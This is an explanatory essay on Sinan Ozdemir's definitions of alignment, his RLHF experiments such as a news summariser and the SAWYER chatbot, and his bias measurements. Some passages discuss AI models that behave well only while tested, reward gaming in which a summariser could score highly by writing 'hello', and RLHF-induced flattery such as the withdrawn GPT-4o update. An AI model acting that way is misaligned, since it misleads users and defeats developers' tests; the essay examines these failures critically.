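# Sinan Ozdemir on bias, alignment tuning and misuse risks in deployed language models

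## Ozdemir's work and his definition of alignment

Sinan Ozdemir is a data scientist, entrepreneur and teacher who writes for developers building products on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of his writing is about alignment, by which he means any process that makes a model behave as its human users expect. AI safety researchers often use the word for something more demanding.

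Ozdemir earned a master's degree in pure mathematics at Johns Hopkins University and lectured there before he went into startups in San Francisco. The author note in Pearson's *Quick Start Guide to Large Language Models* describes his company Kylie.ai as an early generative AI business that combined conversational AI with the automation of routine processes. Ozdemir patented "agentic tool use" there in 2018. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools, such as a search or a program, to carry out a task. He exited the company in 2019. By 2024 he was chief technology officer of LoopGenius, a startup that automates advertising, and an adviser to venture capital firms.

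The first edition of the *Quick Start Guide* appeared in 2023 and the second in 2024. His newsletter, "AI Office Hours", began in June 2023, and several of its posts also introduce sessions he gave at the Open Data Science Conference, including workshops on alignment in autumn 2023 and spring 2024. In the latest post, *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ozdemir (2025) warns developers against choosing a model by its scores on benchmarks, the shared sets of test questions that companies use to compare models. Since then he has focused mostly on agents. In *Building Agentic AI*, Ozdemir (2025) covers how to design and test them, and he discussed the book in January 2026 in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Building Agents 101* (2026). Maven's *Sinan Ozdemir* profile credits him with ten books.

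### What pre-training gives a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, trained to predict the next piece of text. During training, the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of a passage. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next piece more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. This first stage of training is called pre-training. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

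To predict text well, a language model needs more than grammar. To finish a sentence about Einstein's childhood, for example, it must have absorbed something about Einstein. In April 2024 Ozdemir tried to measure how much of this kind of knowledge models gain from pre-training. He fed the names of notable people into 15 models, recorded the numbers each name produced inside the network, and fitted a linear formula to predict the person's year of birth from those numbers. For one middle layer of Meta's Llama 2 13B, the formula accounted for more than half of the variation in birth years, with a typical error of about 80 years. The same procedure found no relationship when he replaced the birth years with random numbers. He concedes that this is a poor way to estimate a birth year, but the people in the database lived between 3500 BC and the present, and the model had received little more than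 their names.

A model can contain a fact and still fail to give it when asked. A purely pre-trained model continues whatever text it is given, and in its training text a question might be followed by an answer, another question or a list of exam options. When Ozdemir put a question to the pre-trained version of Llama 2 7B, it began what looked to him like a multiple-choice item. He had run a similar comparison in November 2023, asking the model who Leonardo da Vinci was. Before any further training, it could not answer. After he trained it on a small collection of instructions and good replies, it could answer that question and others on subjects missing from the collection. The facts were therefore already in the model, and the extra training had mostly taught it to respond to questions with answers.

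A pre-trained model can also do a good deal with a suitable prompt. The *Quick Start Guide* compares GPT-J, an open model without instruction training, with Google's FLAN-T5, which has had it. GPT-J struggled with a bare instruction but picked up the task from a few worked examples, because examples set up a pattern and pre-training teaches a model to continue patterns. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020 and InstructGPT, the version it trained to follow instructions, in 2022. Ozdemir's explanation for why GPT-3 drew less public attention is roughly that most people do not want to write worked examples to ask for help with a birthday party.

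### The definition

Ozdemir begins the second edition's chapter on alignment, available online as O'Reilly's *AI Alignment*, by warning that the term has no strict technical definition and does not name an algorithm that a developer could simply implement. He takes it to cover any process whose goal is behaviour "in line with the human user's expectations", and remarks on how broad that is.

His other definitions differ in substance. In October 2023 he described alignment as a system behaving in accordance with what a human wants, and in March 2024 as a model behaving according to a certain set of standards and styles. Talking to the host Jon Krohn in the Super Data Science Podcast's *Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), he said most people mean performance in line with human expectation, and called the concept "a bit nebulous". What people expect can differ from what they want, since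 someone may expect a chatbot to flatter them and wish it wouldn't. Standards may also differ from what the user wants or expects, because someone else may set them.

In the podcast, Ozdemir draws a distinction that is more useful than any of these wordings. He says that when OpenAI talks about alignment, it generally means both that the model answers when asked and that it is helpful and not harmful. He treats following instructions as one form of alignment, and staying off certain topics, keeping to guardrails and thinking about harm as another. A developer can train for either without getting the other, and a model with only the first will explain anything to anyone. The distinction is less clean than he makes it sound, since following instructions is a good part of being helpful. The book's chapter divides alignment further, into instructional, behaviour, style and value alignment, under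 the heading "Aligned to Whom and to What End?"

Ozdemir's definition of alignment covers nearly every kind of deliberate training, so a developer learns little from the term alone. When Krohn asked what it would mean to train a model without alignment, Ozdemir had some trouble finding a case. He said training a model for one narrow task might qualify, but such a model also behaves in an expected way, so in some ways that is alignment too.

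Ozdemir's main questions about alignment are what the model is being aligned to and whether that alignment can be quantified. He says "there better be" a way to quantify it, which also means having a data set for the purpose and being able to repeat the test over time. When Krohn suggested that a developer could pick a model from a company known to have spent heavily on alignment, Ozdemir asked how anyone would quantify that.

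Some aims, such as factual accuracy, are easy to measure because public benchmarks like TruthfulQA exist. Others are harder. Ozdemir's example is the "fun mode" of Grok, the chatbot on X, where it is unclear who defines fun and who measures it. One of his own projects falls in between. He wanted news summaries to sound more neutral, so he scored them with a sentiment classifier, a small model that labels text as positive, negative or neutral. The score only measures emotional tone, though, and a summary with a flat tone can still leave out everything one side said.

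### Hard cases

If alignment simply means behaving in line with the user's expectations, a model that helps with a fraud is aligned when the user asked for that help and expected to get it. Ozdemir knows that such requests work. In his chapter on prompts, GPT-3 plays a store attendant, first politely, then as a pirate, then rudely, and finally with open hostility to vegans, each time because the prompt asked for it. He calls the last two an abuse of the system and tells developers to be ready for such outputs.

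His distinction between instructions and guardrails deals with the fraudulent user, but only if someone other than the user sets the guardrails. He partly admits this in a parenthesis in the same chapter, where he says an aligned model responds in line with what the user expected, "at least according to the people in charge of aligning" it. In practice, then, the expectations that count are those of the developer or the company that trained the model. This doesn't stop a dishonest developer from aligning a sales bot to mislead pensioners and carefully measuring the results.

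One response is to use a standard that belongs to neither party, such as law. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first" approach to the alignment problem and says earlier commentators treated law as an umpire that calls fouls on AI systems from above. Law is appealing because it is public and already written down. But it permits much that both users and developers would object to, so it can settle the fraud case without determining what counts as a good answer in ordinary cases.

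The second difficulty is that users disagree with each other. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) reports a study by Michael Ryan, William Held and Diyi Yang of how alignment training affects users around the world. They looked at nine languages, three varieties of English (American, Indian and Nigerian), and opinions in seven countries on moral questions such as whether divorce is acceptable. They found that current methods unintentionally steer many models towards Western tastes and values. Ryan gives an example from earlier work in which a Muslim user asked a chatbot to finish a sentence about going out with friends to drink, and it supplied "whiskey", the word many other users would have expected.

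Yang asks whose preferences the models follow and who is missing, which is close to Ozdemir's "to whom and to what end". The Stanford work adds that perhaps no one chose whose preferences the models would follow. Ryan notes that the English training text comes from English-speaking countries, while the people who rate answers are often in Southeast Asia. Ryan suspects, but has not yet tested, that the ratings introduce part of the bias. A developer who starts from a finished model inherits its biases.

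Ozdemir would probably reply by narrowing the model's job. In October 2023 he pointed out that developers often do not need a model to answer everything, only to do the tasks relevant to their business. A bot that handles refunds for one shop does not need a view on divorce. I think this is right, but narrowing helps more with refunds than with news summaries, and it does not help with a general chatbot, which is meant to serve users who disagree with each other.

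The third case is a model that meets expectations only while somebody is watching. Read literally, Ozdemir's definition counts such a model as not aligned, because it covers behaviour that nobody sees. But to his second question, how a developer would know that a model is aligned, he answered "testing, evaluation". Someone is watching during every test, so a model that behaves well under test and badly elsewhere will pass however often the tests are repeated. Repeating them is still good advice for other reasons. Ozdemir cites a study in which GPT-4's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, a change that a developer who tested once would have missed.

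### Goals as well as outputs

Definitions from safety research differ from his on this point. Stanford HAI's glossary defines alignment as making sure that a system's goals and behaviour match what people actually want, including in new situations. It lists deception, unsafe shortcuts and the pursuit of a metric that misses the real objective among the outcomes to prevent. The inclusion of goals matters because two models can give identical, honest answers to every question on a test even if one is honest generally and the other is honest only when the prompt looks like a test. Their test answers would not distinguish them. A definition that mentions goals at least makes it possible to say that the models differ, and to predict that they will behave differently once deployed.

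Ozdemir's definition does not give people a way to find out which model they have. Researchers cannot read a language model's goal directly, so they have to infer it from the model's behaviour under varied conditions or from the network's internal activity. Ozdemir's birth-year experiment was a simple version of the internal approach, but he was looking for stored facts, and a disposition to behave differently under observation is much harder to find.

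According to a review for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, the philosopher Travis LaCroix defines the alignment problem rather than alignment itself. He describes it as a class of problems that arise when people delegate tasks to an AI system under certain conditions. One condition is that the person delegating lacks relevant information about the system, such as its behaviour, capabilities or training data. Another is that several people are delegating, with different objectives or different access to information. These conditions fit the second and third cases above quite well. They also usually apply to Ozdemir's readers, who build on models that other companies trained and serve customers who want different things.

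The best argument for Ozdemir's definition is the position of developers who rent a model from OpenAI or Google. They cannot inspect the model's goals and usually have no say in how it was trained, so telling them to make sure it has the right goals gives them nothing to act on. They can, however, write down what the product should and should not do, collect examples, and check its behavior against them. Manning's *Evaluations and alignments for AI*, written for the same audience, similarly describes alignment as ensuring that a system performs as intended, and evaluation as measuring what it actually does. "As intended" is arguably the better phrase because it makes clearer whose wishes count.

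Ozdemir has also become warier of his second question. In the 2024 podcast he described benchmarks as tests that "we all more or less agree" show a model to be aligned if it does well. A year later, in *Beyond Benchmarks*, he quoted Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He told developers to use public benchmarks only to shortlist models, and to write their own tests for the rest of the evaluation. This is an improvement, because a test written for one product is harder for a model's maker to train towards, and writing it forces the developer to answer the first question before the second.

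Ozdemir's newest book, *Building Agentic AI* (2026), gives alignment much less space than the second edition of the *Quick Start Guide*, which had a chapter of some thirty pages on it. The contents list on InformIT's page for the new book shows about two pages on alignment and a later case study on agents that comply with policies. A written policy is about as explicit as an expectation can get, and a developer can test an agent against each clause. But a policy covers only the situations its author thought of. An agent that sends messages and runs programs will meet others, usually with nobody watching, and the developer then relies on whatever the model's makers trained into it.

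## How he trains a model to behave as wanted

Ozdemir's full training recipe has three stages. He trains a model on examples of good answers, trains a second model to score answers, and then uses those scores to train the first model further. OpenAI made this sequence standard with InstructGPT in 2022. Ozdemir teaches developers to do it cheaply, and for narrower purposes such as making news summaries sound more neutral.

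### Learning from examples

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example prompts paired with good answers. It works like pre-training but uses far less text, and the network predicts each good answer piece by piece. The penalty for each piece, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct next piece. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training lowers the total loss over the whole answer.

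Lambert (2026) writes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that InstructGPT was trained on roughly ten thousand examples and Tülu 3, an open model he helped build in 2024, on about a million. Nathan Lambert is a friend of Ozdemir's and has been a guest on his podcast.

Ozdemir thinks this method falls short when the aim is hard to specify. In AI Office Hours' *Harnessing LLM Alignment*, from October 2023, he asks how anyone would program neutrality or ethical behaviour into a loss function, and says that arguably nobody can. The loss compares the model's guesses with an example one piece at a time, whereas neutrality is a property of a whole summary. A developer could still collect neutral examples and hope the model learns what they have in common, but someone would then have to go through all the training data. Ozdemir makes this point in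 AI Office Hours' *LLMs Aligned! But to what end?*, from March 2024, using the example of deciding whether each answer is "funny enough". Scoring finished answers is less work, since most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier even if they couldn't write either.

This is a good argument about labour but a weaker one about what is possible. Someone still has to decide what counts as funny, and with reinforcement learning they just express that decision through scores instead of examples. Ozdemir himself said on the Super Data Science Podcast in 2024 that good example conversations can teach a chatbot to avoid unwanted topics.

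### Learning from scores

A reward model supplies the scores. To train one, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer people preferred. The reward model gives each answer a number, and the difference between the numbers determines the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

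If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%. If they preferred A, the loss is 0.31. If they preferred B, it is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes its own answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. The training program then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the cycle repeats. When the scores reflect human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ozdemir prefers the wider term "reinforcement learning from feedback" because any classifier can supply the score.

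With nothing to hold it back, the model would drift towards whatever odd text happens to score well. The training program therefore maximises a difference:

average reward − β × drift from the original model

The original model is the one that reinforcement learning started from, and β is a number the developer sets. Drift is the KL divergence of the new model from the original. To estimate it, the program takes answers that the new model writes, subtracts each answer's log probability under the original model from its log probability under the new one, and averages the differences.

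Suppose β is 0.1. One answer gets a reward of 0.8, but the new model is twenty times as likely to write it as the original was. The natural logarithm of twenty is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3, leaving 0.5. A duller answer with a reward of 0.6, which the new model is no more likely to write than the original was, keeps the full 0.6, so training favours it.

Ozdemir describes the penalty as depending on how far the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, have moved from their original values. Strictly, the formula compares the probabilities that the original and tuned models give to text, so the parameters can change a lot without any penalty if those probabilities stay the same.

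Many developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dominated open models in 2024, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert estimates that it achieves about 80% or more of the final performance and is far cheaper to run. Ozdemir stayed with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and promised to explain to his workshop audience why it works better in the long run. PPO makes sense for his news summariser in any case, because he had ready-made classifiers and no pairs of preferred and rejected summaries.

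### The news summariser

Ozdemir started from FLAN-T5, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, so he could go straight to reinforcement learning. He gave the model batches of news articles and rewarded each summary with a weighted sum of two scores. One score came from a grammar classifier and the other from the sentiment classifier, which was built for tweets. From the sentiment classifier he used the raw score for "neutral", which can fall below zero. In his examples, that score is 0.85 for "hello", −0.75 for "I love you!" and −0.57 for "I hate you".

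The table combines these tone scores with grammar scores and weights that are purely illustrative.

| Text | Tone score (Ozdemir's) | Grammar score (invented) | Reward with weights of 0.8 for tone, 0.2 for grammar | Reward with weights of 0.4 for tone, 0.6 for grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hello" | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| "I love you!" | −0.75 | 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| "I hate you" | −0.57 | 1.0 | −0.26 | 0.37 |

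"Hello" scores 1.18 higher than "I love you!" when most of the weight is on tone, but only 0.34 higher when most of it is on grammar, so training then pushes the model much less to change its tone. The developer therefore has to choose the weights according to what they care about, because no amount of training data can determine them.

One weakness in the design is that both classifiers in Ozdemir's code read only the summary, not the article. They reward flat, grammatical text, so a model that answered "hello" to every news story would get an excellent tone score. The drift penalty is the main thing preventing this, because the original FLAN-T5 would almost never summarise an article that way.

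Ozdemir reports a subtle increase in both scores over the whole validation set, the data kept aside for checking, and found that the model summarised about as well as before. The small gain is unsurprising if FLAN-T5's summaries were already grammatical and fairly neutral. Since the same two classifiers also supplied the rewards, the gain shows that the training raised the scores it targeted, but not that readers would find the summaries more neutral. Testing that would require readers, or at least a classifier that had no part in the training.

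A tone classifier misses much of what people mean by bias. "Burglaries rose after the hostel opened" contains no emotional words but implies that the hostel is to blame. "Forty people drowned when the ferry sank" may be impartial, but a sentiment classifier is likely to mark it as negative because the news is bad. Training a model on such scores rewards it for softening accurate reports of terrible events, but not for removing insinuations.

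Ozdemir's own example of success has this problem. He notes that after training, the model used words like "announced" where it had previously used "scrapped". Announcing a tax is the opposite of scrapping one. The change is harmless if the rest of the sentence still makes clear that the tax was cancelled, but the reward would be much the same if it did not.

*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues) also used reinforcement learning to make answers on sensitive topics neutral, but it chose a better target by defining neutral as informative, diverse and impartial. A calm answer that left out one side would fail on diversity. The method scored 99.08% on overall quality, compared with 97.06% for the best alternative, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The alternative's score suggests that Ozdemir was too pessimistic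 about next-word prediction. Well-chosen examples can apparently teach most of the paper's definition of neutrality, and reinforcement learning then removes about two thirds of the remaining failures.

### SAWYER

Ozdemir's larger project uses all three stages. SAWYER, short for "Sinan's Attempt at Wise Yet Engaging Responses", began as the purely pre-trained Llama 2 7B. He fine-tuned it on conversations, then used a data set of scored replies to train RoBERTa, a small model that reads text but does not write it, to tell preferred replies from the others. Finally, SAWYER answered new prompts, RoBERTa scored the answers, and he used PPO to update SAWYER based on those scores. Ozdemir did all this on a single graphics processor (GPU).

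The fine-tuned model answered questions, and the final model answered them more chattily. Ozdemir admits that his example is rather cherry-picked, so he also scored both models on a set of test conversations. After reinforcement learning, the average reward was higher and the rewards varied much less, and he reports the change as statistically significant.

He rightly takes the smaller variation to mean that SAWYER earns high rewards more consistently, but a model could get the same result by using one style that RoBERTa scores highly for every answer. The reward figures alone cannot distinguish reliable quality from sameness, so it would help to measure how much the answers differ from each other as well. Ozdemir was aware of the general issue, since his list of workshop topics included why higher rewards are not always good.

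He then ran both versions on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy, and on the world religions questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The scores were about the same. He concluded that reinforcement learning can make models' conversation more human but "does not inherently increase their factual accuracy or understanding of the world".

Ozdemir's teaching follows the same division. His course notes, *Alignment and Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list a workshop on updating a later Llama model's knowledge through further pre-training separately from the notebooks on rewards. Pearson's second edition of the *Quick Start Guide* rebuilds SAWYER on Llama 3 and also treats new knowledge as a separate topic.

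Many researchers held a similar view at the time. Lambert quotes a 2023 paper, *LIMA*, which says that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. This view also matters for safety. In an example from Latent Space's *RLHF 201*, training a model to refuse requests for a computer virus makes the instructions hard to extract but leaves the knowledge in the network.

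SAWYER is weak evidence for such a general claim, however. It is one small model, and its rewards came from RoBERTa, a classifier that had learned which replies people prefer and could not look anything up. There is little reason to expect more right answers from a reward that does not depend on whether an answer is right. The experiment supports the narrower remark Ozdemir makes just before his conclusion, that rewarding a model for answering in a way people prefer should not be expected to make it "smarter".

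### Rewards for correct answers

The broader conclusion has not held up, because developers changed the reward. A program can check the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, or run the model's code against tests, so no reward model is necessary. Tülu 3 named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model in 2025.

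The training loop is otherwise close to the one Ozdemir used. The model writes several lines or pages of working and then an answer. If the answer is correct, the training program makes both the working and the answer more probable. Nobody has to write an example of good reasoning. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or trying another approach, earn more reward, so the model uses them more often.

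OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed that reinforcement learning could be scaled up much further. According to Lambert, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for this training improved o1's results by a roughly similar amount, as did each tenfold increase in the text the model wrote while working on a problem. Lambert also describes the training of Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and its performance was still rising when the team had to stop. Ozdemir ran the same kind of loop on a single GPU, which would need some 6,000 days to do as much work.

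Reinforcement learning can greatly improve reasoning when the reward depends on getting the right answer. Even if SAWYER had improved in this way, Ozdemir's test would probably have missed much of the gain, because much of it comes from writing out the working, and he asked only for direct answers.

It is less clear how much of this is new ability. In Lambert's account of earlier post-training, the pre-trained model sets a ceiling and later training helps the model reach it. He leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches something new or only draws out more of what is already there. The difference may not matter much to a user with a hard problem that the model can now solve and previously could not. Either way, part of Ozdemir's claim holds. Rewarding a model for correct algebra will not teach it when a minor poet was born, and for facts missing from its training it still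 needs new text or a way to look them up.

Checkable rewards also do little for the summariser, because a program can confirm that an answer is 42 but not that a summary is fair to both sides. For tone, humour and tact, developers still depend on preferences or on classifiers like Ozdemir's, which bring their own problems.

### Criticisms of RLHF

One problem is flattery, because people tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them. A reward model learns this preference from their ratings, and the language model learns it from the reward model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said that the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals limiting flattery.

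SAWYER's results are consistent with the same fault. Its rewards rose while its accuracy stayed flat, so RoBERTa was not rewarding accuracy. TruthfulQA would not reveal flattery either, because its questions don't include a user's opinion. A simple check is to ask each question twice, once plainly and once with the user confidently giving a wrong answer, and count how often the model changes its reply. The news summariser is safer from flattery because its classifiers have no opinions for the model to agree with, which is an advantage of Ozdemir's wider notion of feedback.

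Reinforcement learning is more exposed to gaming, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and lists it as the main challenge of RLHF, because a learned reward only approximates what people want. Ozdemir quotes Goodhart's law as a warning about benchmarks, but it applies at least as strongly to his own two classifiers, since a summariser could score well on both by writing "hello". In his experiment, the short training and the drift penalty kept the problem small. A developer who trained for longer, or lowered β to get a larger gain, would have to read the summaries to check whether they had improved.

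Gaming can be hard to notice because the text often still looks good. Summarisation, an early success of RLHF, is a useful example. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* described in 2020 how a model of human preferences could train a summariser for Reddit posts. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues trained newer models on Reddit posts and news articles and found that ordinary RLHF raised the rewards but reduced the variation in emotional tone by 30–40%. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF versions flatter, rating them 2.1 on average, against 3.4 for those from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning.

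Their explanation is less convincing than the finding. They mainly blame the drift penalty, but that penalty pulls the model back towards the fine-tuned version, whose summaries had the most varied tone. A stronger penalty should therefore preserve emotion, yet in their results emotion decreased. Still, if the flattening is real, a developer who trains on human preferences may unintentionally get neutral-sounding summaries. That would be welcome in a news digest, but a summary of customer complaints would lose information about how angry the customers are.

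The remaining criticism is about whose preferences the scores represent, the question the Stanford work on Western bias addresses. Lambert notes that human raters are playing a smaller part, since much of what developers still call human feedback now comes from AI.

Replacing the raters with classifiers, as Ozdemir did for the summariser, does not remove the issue. His tone classifier learned what "neutral" means from text that people had labelled, and the grammar score is based on other people's judgements of correct English. A grammar classifier of this kind may well give a lower score to a sentence that is ordinary in Nigerian or Indian English. Ozdemir did not test for this, but a developer could do so before any training by comparing the classifier's scores for published news from Lagos and Delhi with its scores for news from London.

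## What he means by bias and how he measures it

Ozdemir uses "bias" in the everyday sense of treating one group of people worse than another, as when a grammar classifier marks down Nigerian English. He also uses it for positional bias, a model's tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt. This can occur when no people are involved, for example when an agent picks a tool. Posts about both appear under "Bias + Ethics" in his newsletter. In April 2025 he also applied the word to quirks in benchmark questions that let a model score well by taking a shortcut.

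Social bias, the unequal treatment of groups, is harder to measure than positional bias. A developer can change the name on a CV and see whether the model's answer changes, but someone still has to decide what a fair set of answers would look like. Testing for positional bias doesn't require that decision, because the order of two answers or five tools should make no difference. In his experiments with language models, Ozdemir has measured positional bias numerically but has mostly given single examples of social bias. His more systematic work on social bias concerns a much simpler kind of model.

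### Predicting who will reoffend

Ozdemir's textbook chapter *Bias and fairness* uses data on people assessed with COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, to predict recidivism, meaning whether a convicted person will offend again. According to the University of Washington's *Fairness in ML*, almost all 50 US states have used COMPAS, and in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that its scores differed significantly by race among people who had committed the same crime. Ozdemir used the data again in *Principles of Data Science* (2024). The records cover offenders screened in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. In both books, he reminds readers that each row summarises years of somebody's life.

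He first explores the records, compares definitions of fairness, builds an ordinary model as a baseline and measures how it treats each group. He then changes the data before training, a step called preprocessing, to try to remove bias without making the model perform worse.

Ozdemir distinguishes disparate treatment, which is using a protected trait such as race to decide a case, from disparate impact, where a rule produces unequal results for different groups even if it never refers to the trait. Deleting race from the data therefore doesn't rule out disparate impact. *M57*, a set of Dalhousie University course notes, gives the example of a loan model that isn't given race but can infer much of it from postcodes and school names. If lenders approved one group less often in the past, the model learns that pattern too.

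To measure disparate impact, a developer needs a definition of equal results, and several reasonable definitions conflict. In an invented example, a model assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups, and half of group A and a fifth of group B later reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled high risk | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| High-risk labels that are correct | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
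| Reoffenders the model catches | 350 of 500 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |

The model's maker can point out that a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. But someone in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get the label as a similar person in group B. The conflict follows from arithmetic:

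share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled = r / (1 − r) × (1 − p) / p × c

Here r is the share of the group that reoffends, p is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and c is the share of reoffenders the model catches. If p and c are the same for both groups but r differs, the share of people wrongly labelled must differ too, unless every high-risk label is correct.

So whether a developer can remove bias without losing performance depends on which row of the table counts as bias and which as performance. Preprocessing involves a similar choice. A developer could replace each person's number of previous offences with their rank within their own racial group. This closes a gap that may come partly from heavier policing of one group, but people of different races with identical records now get different inputs. This reduces disparate impact by introducing a form of disparate treatment,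 and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### The mannequin

Recidivism records show who was caught reoffending, so a developer can compare each prediction with them. There is no such record for a model that generates text or images, and Ozdemir's evidence about these models is much more informal.

In January 2024 he described asking GPT-4 for help with a wedding outfit on the theme of "casual beach formal". He asked to see the outfit on a mannequin with brown hair and got a slim, handsome figure. He then asked for his own proportions, several trouser sizes larger and about four to six inches shorter, and the figure barely changed. It changed little more when he asked for love handles. When he asked for an arm growing out of the mannequin's head, GPT-4 drew something like an android. The third arm appeared only after his next request, for a shorter and stouter body. Finally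 he asked for the original outfit on an Indian friend and got much the same face with slightly different skin.

Ozdemir says that this is not a research study and that he did little repeated testing. The pictures are consistent with a bias against heavier bodies, but they could also have more ordinary causes. Shop mannequins are nearly always thin, so the word "mannequin" may have led to thin figures. GPT-4 also passed its requests to a separate image model, and either model could have dropped the detail about size.

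A better test would ask for "a man" instead of a mannequin, many times, with equal numbers of requests for heavier and thinner bodies. People who did not know the requests would then judge the pictures. The system would be biased by body size if only the requests for heavier bodies failed. If both kinds failed, it would be bad at changing a picture when asked. The third arm appeared late, which suggests that poor editing was at least part of the problem.

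### Social bias in what language models write

In "Alignment as a Bias Mitigator", a section of Pearson's second edition of the *Quick Start Guide*, Ozdemir asks Llama 2 what kinds of jobs men and women enjoy and excel at. He also warns that personas like his anti-vegan store attendant can reinforce negative stereotypes, but with such a persona the user asks for the prejudice. The jobs question reveals more about the model, since the user invites a generalisation without asking for an offensive one.

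It is still a direct question, though, and a model can learn to answer it politely while treating men and women differently in its decisions. Hiring tests check those decisions. The Register (2025) reported on a study that had open models recommend men or women for interview callbacks, then compared the pay of the jobs for which they chose each sex. Converted from the study's logarithmic units, the women's jobs paid roughly 9% less than the men's with Granite and Llama 3.1, 48% less with Gemma and 57% less with Ministral. With Llama 3, the men's jobs paid about 14% less, so upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 would have reversed the direction of the gap.

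Other tests find a preference for women. Marginal Revolution's *Politically correct LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which David Rozado had 22 models choose between job candidates, and the models preferred women overall. They also favored candidates with pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after their names, although neither sex nor pronouns indicates ability to do the job. Candidates with pronouns beat those without by 53% to 47%, and this preference was statistically significant in 17 of the 22 models.

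Both studies can be right, because a model could pick women more often and still steer them towards worse-paid work. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the method will be more useful to a developer than the figures.

Marginal Revolution asks whether the results mean that more alignment work is needed or reflect alignment work that companies have already done. The question is relevant to Ozdemir because his section heading presents alignment as a remedy for bias. A company that trains a model hard against one stereotype could give it the opposite bias. Hiring results from finished models cannot show whether this happened, but a developer could run the same test on one model before and after alignment training. Ozdemir compared SAWYER's factual accuracy in this way.

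Measured bias also depends on the standard used for comparison. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) tested models on male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced professions, using US labour statistics. They measured bias against an equal split between the sexes and, separately, against the real share of men and women in each job. Models that generate text showed no bias against the equal split but notable bias against the real shares. For example, if 90% of the people in a job are women and a model writes "she" half the time, it matches the equal split but falls 40 percentage points short of the real share. An equal split makes sense for a story generator that should not suggest some jobs are closed to men. The real shares are clearly better for a program that estimates how many women a policy would affect. Anyone scoring answers to Ozdemir's jobs question would first need to make a similar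 choice.

Training against one bias may also worsen another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) calls this bias spillover and notes that most fairness training for language models targets one trait at a time. The researchers trained three open models against gender bias and then measured fairness on nine traits. A developer who tested such a model only with questions about men's and women's jobs would miss any harm to other groups.

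### GPT-4 as a judge

An AI judge is a language model that grades other models' answers. Developers like AI judges because they are faster and cheaper than people, and they can also supply the preferences for reinforcement learning. In December 2023 Ozdemir tested how well GPT-4 graded answers, after reading a Hugging Face post on whether models can label data like humans.

He gave GPT-4 a question and two answers, and asked for a reason followed by a score from 1 to 9. A score of 1 meant a strong preference for the first answer, 9 meant a strong preference for the second, and 5 meant that either would do. He ran 4,877 pairs, about 3% of his data, and stopped as the bill approached $200.

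His data had a separate rating for each answer, so he had to convert each pair of ratings into a single reference score on the same scale. He subtracted the first answer's rating from the second's, which gives a number between −10 and 10, and mapped that range onto 1 to 9. A straight-line conversion would be:

reference score = 5 + 0.4 × (rating of answer 2 − rating of answer 1)

Ratings of 8 and 3, for example, would give a reference score of 3, a moderate preference for the first answer.

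GPT-4 matched the reference score exactly in 6% of cases and came within one point in 25%. Ozdemir concluded that models cannot really label data as people do. GPT-4 also did worse than chance on both measures. A judge that picked whole numbers from 1 to 9 at random would match exactly about 11% of the time and come within one point about a third of the time. The second figure would be lower if many reference scores lay at the ends of the scale, but Ozdemir's clustered around 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

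GPT-4 did worse than a random number generator on this measure, probably because its scores and the reference scores were spread differently across the scale, rather than because it was worse at comparing answers. GPT-4 tended to avoid the middle, and a score of 8 against a reference of 6 counts as a miss even though both favour the second answer. The conversion could also produce fractions, such as 5.4, that GPT-4's whole numbers could never match exactly. A fairer measure would ignore the strength of the preference and count how often GPT-4 and the reference favoured the same answer.

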